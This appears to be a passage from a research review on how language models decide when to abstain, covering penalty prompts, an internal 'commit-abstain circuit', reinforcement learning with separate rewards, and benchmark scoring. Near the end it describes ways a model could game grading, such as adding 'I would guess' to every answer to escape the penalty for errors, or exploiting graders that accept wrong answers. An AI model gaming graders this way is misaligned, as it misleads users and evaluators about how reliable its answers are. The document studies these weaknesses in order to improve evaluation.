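Raising the deduction for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have stopped nearly all answers, but it had almost no effect. With a deduction of 100, the model lost about 29 points per question, whereas always abstaining would have gained it 0.4. Raising the reward for abstaining had a much larger effect, but even at 40 points, when no answer was worth giving, the model still answered about 43 per cent of the questions. Multiplying the reward for a correct answer, the deduction and the reward for abstaining by the same factor barely changed its behaviour, which is correct because the break-even point stays the same.

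Changing a prompt's wording can affect coverage more than changing the points it assigns. Zong and colleagues' full prompt includes five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Removing them raised coverage from 0.56 to 0.68, a far bigger change than multiplying the deduction by 100 produced. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut the coverage of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to 0.2 per cent. The same instruction cut GPT-5 mini's coverage to 29 per cent but left Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's at 70 per cent. Anyone who wants to set an error rate through the prompt therefore has to test the prompt on the particular model.

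Zong and colleagues also compared their full prompt with a threshold on the model's stated confidence, at equal coverage. When the model abstained, they asked for its best guess to see whether abstaining had prevented an error or lost a correct answer.

| Model | Coverage | Wrong answers, full prompt | Wrong answers, confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.564 | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.706 | 32.2% | 33.0% |
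| Llama-3-8B | 0.447 | 51.5% | 57.1% |

The threshold was better for GPT-5 mini, the prompt was clearly better for Llama-3-8B, and the difference for Gemini was within the margin of error. A threshold is practical because users can move it and see coverage change. But a model's stated confidence needs correcting before being compared with t. Even with the full prompt, Gemini's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 31 percentage points on the questions it answered.

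### What happens inside the model

One explanation for this weak response is that a model may hold information about its own uncertainty without using it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, where either nobody knows the answer or the accompanying text leaves out the necessary fact.

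Before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible word. Nguyen and colleagues calculate a margin by subtracting the highest score among words that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", from the highest score among all other words. A positive margin means that the model is about to answer, and a negative one that it is about to abstain. The sign of the margin matched the model's full reply in 97.6 per cent of cases. A randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one 81 per cent of the time. But on average 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin, so the model answered them.

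The researchers then searched for the parts of each network that drive the margin, and found that a median of 5.2 per cent of components were enough to account for it. Components that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining mostly act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

To test this, Nguyen and colleagues amplified each group. Amplifying the abstaining components by a factor of up to 3 cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent, but raised the share of answerable questions on which they abstained from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent. The two changes are nearly equal in size, much like the effect of moving the threshold for answering. The models still answered some unanswerable questions when these components were amplified by a factor of 1,000, whereas amplifying the answering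 components by a factor of 10 nearly eliminated abstentions on answerable questions.

A small separate network that reads these components decided correctly in 81.4 per cent of cases, compared with 69.2 per cent for the sign of the margin. It abstained on 12.7 per cent of the answerable questions and, if there were equal numbers of both kinds of question, these figures imply that it answered about 24.5 per cent of the unanswerable ones. It therefore makes fewer errors with fewer abstentions, and is better than the margin whatever the penalty for abstaining, provided that the models' replies to answerable questions are right. This condition matters because the study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the main problem in SimpleQA.

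The small network plays the same role as the separate abstainer in the section on training losses. Its threshold is set using validation data, so a user who knows the penalty for abstaining could choose a different threshold without changing the language model.

### Training with three rewards

Developers can also build the deduction into training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates replies, a grader gives each reply a reward, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. The usual reward for factual questions is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, which encourages guessing for the same reason as accuracy scores do. Methods such as TruthRL and the "reinforced hesitation" of *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) instead give separate rewards for a right answer, an abstention and an error.

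The formula for I-CALM's points applies here too, and several sets of rewards share the same break-even probability.

| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answer if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −100 | 0.990 |

With the rewards for correct answers and abstentions fixed, the reward for a wrong answer sets how confident a model must be before it should answer. A harsh deduction can make a model always abstain from early in training, as happened with Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-10. If a model is right on 30 per cent of questions and can't yet tell which ones, answering earns −1.8 on average when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 3, while abstaining earns 0.

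*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the form in the fifth row, with rewards of 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for an error, so an answer earns p − t on average. The scale of the rewards doesn't affect the best decision at a single threshold, but it matters when one model trains on many thresholds at once. At t = 0.99, the form that gives 1 for a right answer deducts 99 for an error, so a few questions with high thresholds would dominate the training. In the paper's form, no reward is larger than 1 in size.

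This second form also has a useful property when the threshold is random. Suppose that t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a model has probability p of being right but answers whenever t is below some number q. Its average reward is

pq − q²/2 = p²/2 − (p − q)²/2.

A model gets its best average score when q, the chance of being right that it acts on, equals p, its true chance. Any other q lowers that score by half the squared difference between p and q. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time but acts as if it were right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.135 on average instead of 0.18. Training on random stated thresholds therefore rewards a model for acting on its true chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and note that anyone can check for it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without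 asking the model for a probability.

Models have been slow to learn to adjust their abstention to the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that one group put t in the prompt during reinforcement learning, but the model's decisions were still insensitive to t. In the reinforced-hesitation experiments, a single model that received the deduction in its prompt responded only weakly to it, whereas separate models, each trained with one fixed deduction, beat an external confidence threshold when the deduction was high. The reward can therefore change a model's behaviour, but a developer whose users need different penalties may have to train a model for each, just as SelectiveNet needs a separate model for each coverage target.

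### Better abstaining or better answering?

A model can score higher after such training without getting better at choosing when to abstain. A model that always answers and is right on half of all questions scores 0 when each wrong answer loses 1 point. If more training raises its accuracy to 60 per cent, it scores 0.2, still without abstaining. Leo Feng and co-authors found that the gains from learned abstention in image classifiers came from a better classifier.

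The forced guesses in I-CALM offer one way to separate the two effects. If the model's accuracy with forced guesses stays the same and its score rises, the abstentions have improved. Zong and colleagues found only modest changes in forced accuracy, as one would expect from a method that changes only the prompt. The comparison matters more for reinforcement learning, which changes the model.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares two approaches on short factual questions, using the p − t rule to score every method. In one, the model receives a threshold and either answers or writes "IDK". In the other, the model always gives its best short answer and a separate filter accepts or rejects it.

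The scoring of faulty output can favour a filter over a model that decides for itself whether to answer. If such a model returns an empty or truncated reply, the study counts an error, which loses 0.85 points at t = 0.85. A filter rejects an invalid candidate and scores 0. If 4 per cent of replies are faulty, this rule alone puts the filter 0.034 points per question ahead. That difference isn't negligible, because even a model that is always right scores only 0.15 at t = 0.85.

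### Scoreboards that deduct points

A few published scores already penalise errors. Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score", which adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues think this is better than accuracy but object that its 50 per cent confidence threshold for answering doesn't suit every use.

The AI testing company Artificial Analysis runs a knowledge benchmark called AA-Omniscience. According to the blog Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 57 per cent of its questions right in spring 2026, a record at the time, with a "hallucination rate" of 86 per cent. The two figures add up to more than 100, so the second can't be a share of all questions. If it is the share of errors among the questions that the model didn't get right, the model was wrong on 37 per cent of all questions and abstained on 6 per cent. It would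 then score 20 out of 100 if each wrong answer lost one point, and −54 if each lost three.

On that reading, the hallucination rate is a poor guide to how much harm the errors do. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and one incorrectly would have a rate of 100 per cent, while a model that answers 10 correctly, answers 45 incorrectly and abstains on 45 would have a rate of 50 per cent. The first model's penalised score is far higher at every deduction up to 99.

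Another common statistic, calibration error, measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions, reports it alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues show that it can't replace a deduction for wrong answers. A model that gives only wrong answers with 0 per cent confidence has no calibration error, while a model that gives only right answers with 0 per cent confidence has the largest possible error.

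### Whose price, and what counts as an error?

The right deduction for a wrong answer depends on the user and the question. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym with a made-up weight limit for a lift, which could get someone killed. In the four-model test, when no rule was stated, about 34 per cent of the Gemini 3 Pro answers that the agreement check blocked were right, compared with about 29 per cent for Grok 4, 23 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 19 per cent for GPT-5. Someone who is brainstorming and is happy with a 30 per cent chance of a right answer should therefore use Gemini without the check, while a pharmacist should keep it.

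Kalai and colleagues accept that a benchmark can't account for how much errors and abstentions matter to each user. They argue that stating the threshold makes grading fair even if the number is arbitrary, because all models are then graded by the same stated rule. But users rarely state a threshold, so a model could do well on such tests and still misjudge what an ordinary user wants. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests with unstated rules are more realistic and could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error is.

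The preprint suggests counting a reply as an error if it contains any falsehood, which creates a problem for long answers. Suppose a model writes a biography with 50 claims, each with an independent 98 per cent chance of being true. The biography has a 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent, chance of containing no errors, so at t = 0.5 the model should refuse to write it, although on average 49 of the claims would be true. Penalising each false claim separately would let the model apply Chow's rule to each claim and leave out the doubtful ones, but a grader would then have to divide the text into claims and check every one. A count of false claims would also treat them all alike, although some matter more than others.

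Some replies fall between answering and abstaining. "Sometime in autumn" is less useful than a date but more useful than "I don't know", and "I would guess" warns the reader without withholding the answer. A grader that can only mark replies as right, wrong or abstaining has to fit these replies into one of those categories, and models will learn to exploit the choice. If hedged errors counted as abstentions and hedged right answers counted as right, a model could add "I would guess" to every answer and never receive the penalty for a wrong answer.

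Many benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and such graders sometimes accept wrong answers, especially long ones. This weakens the deduction. If a grader accepts a share f of wrong answers as right, answering pays when

p > (t − f) / (1 − f).

With t = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the break-even probability falls from 0.5 to 0.44. With t = 0.1 and the same f, it falls to 0, so guessing is again the best policy.
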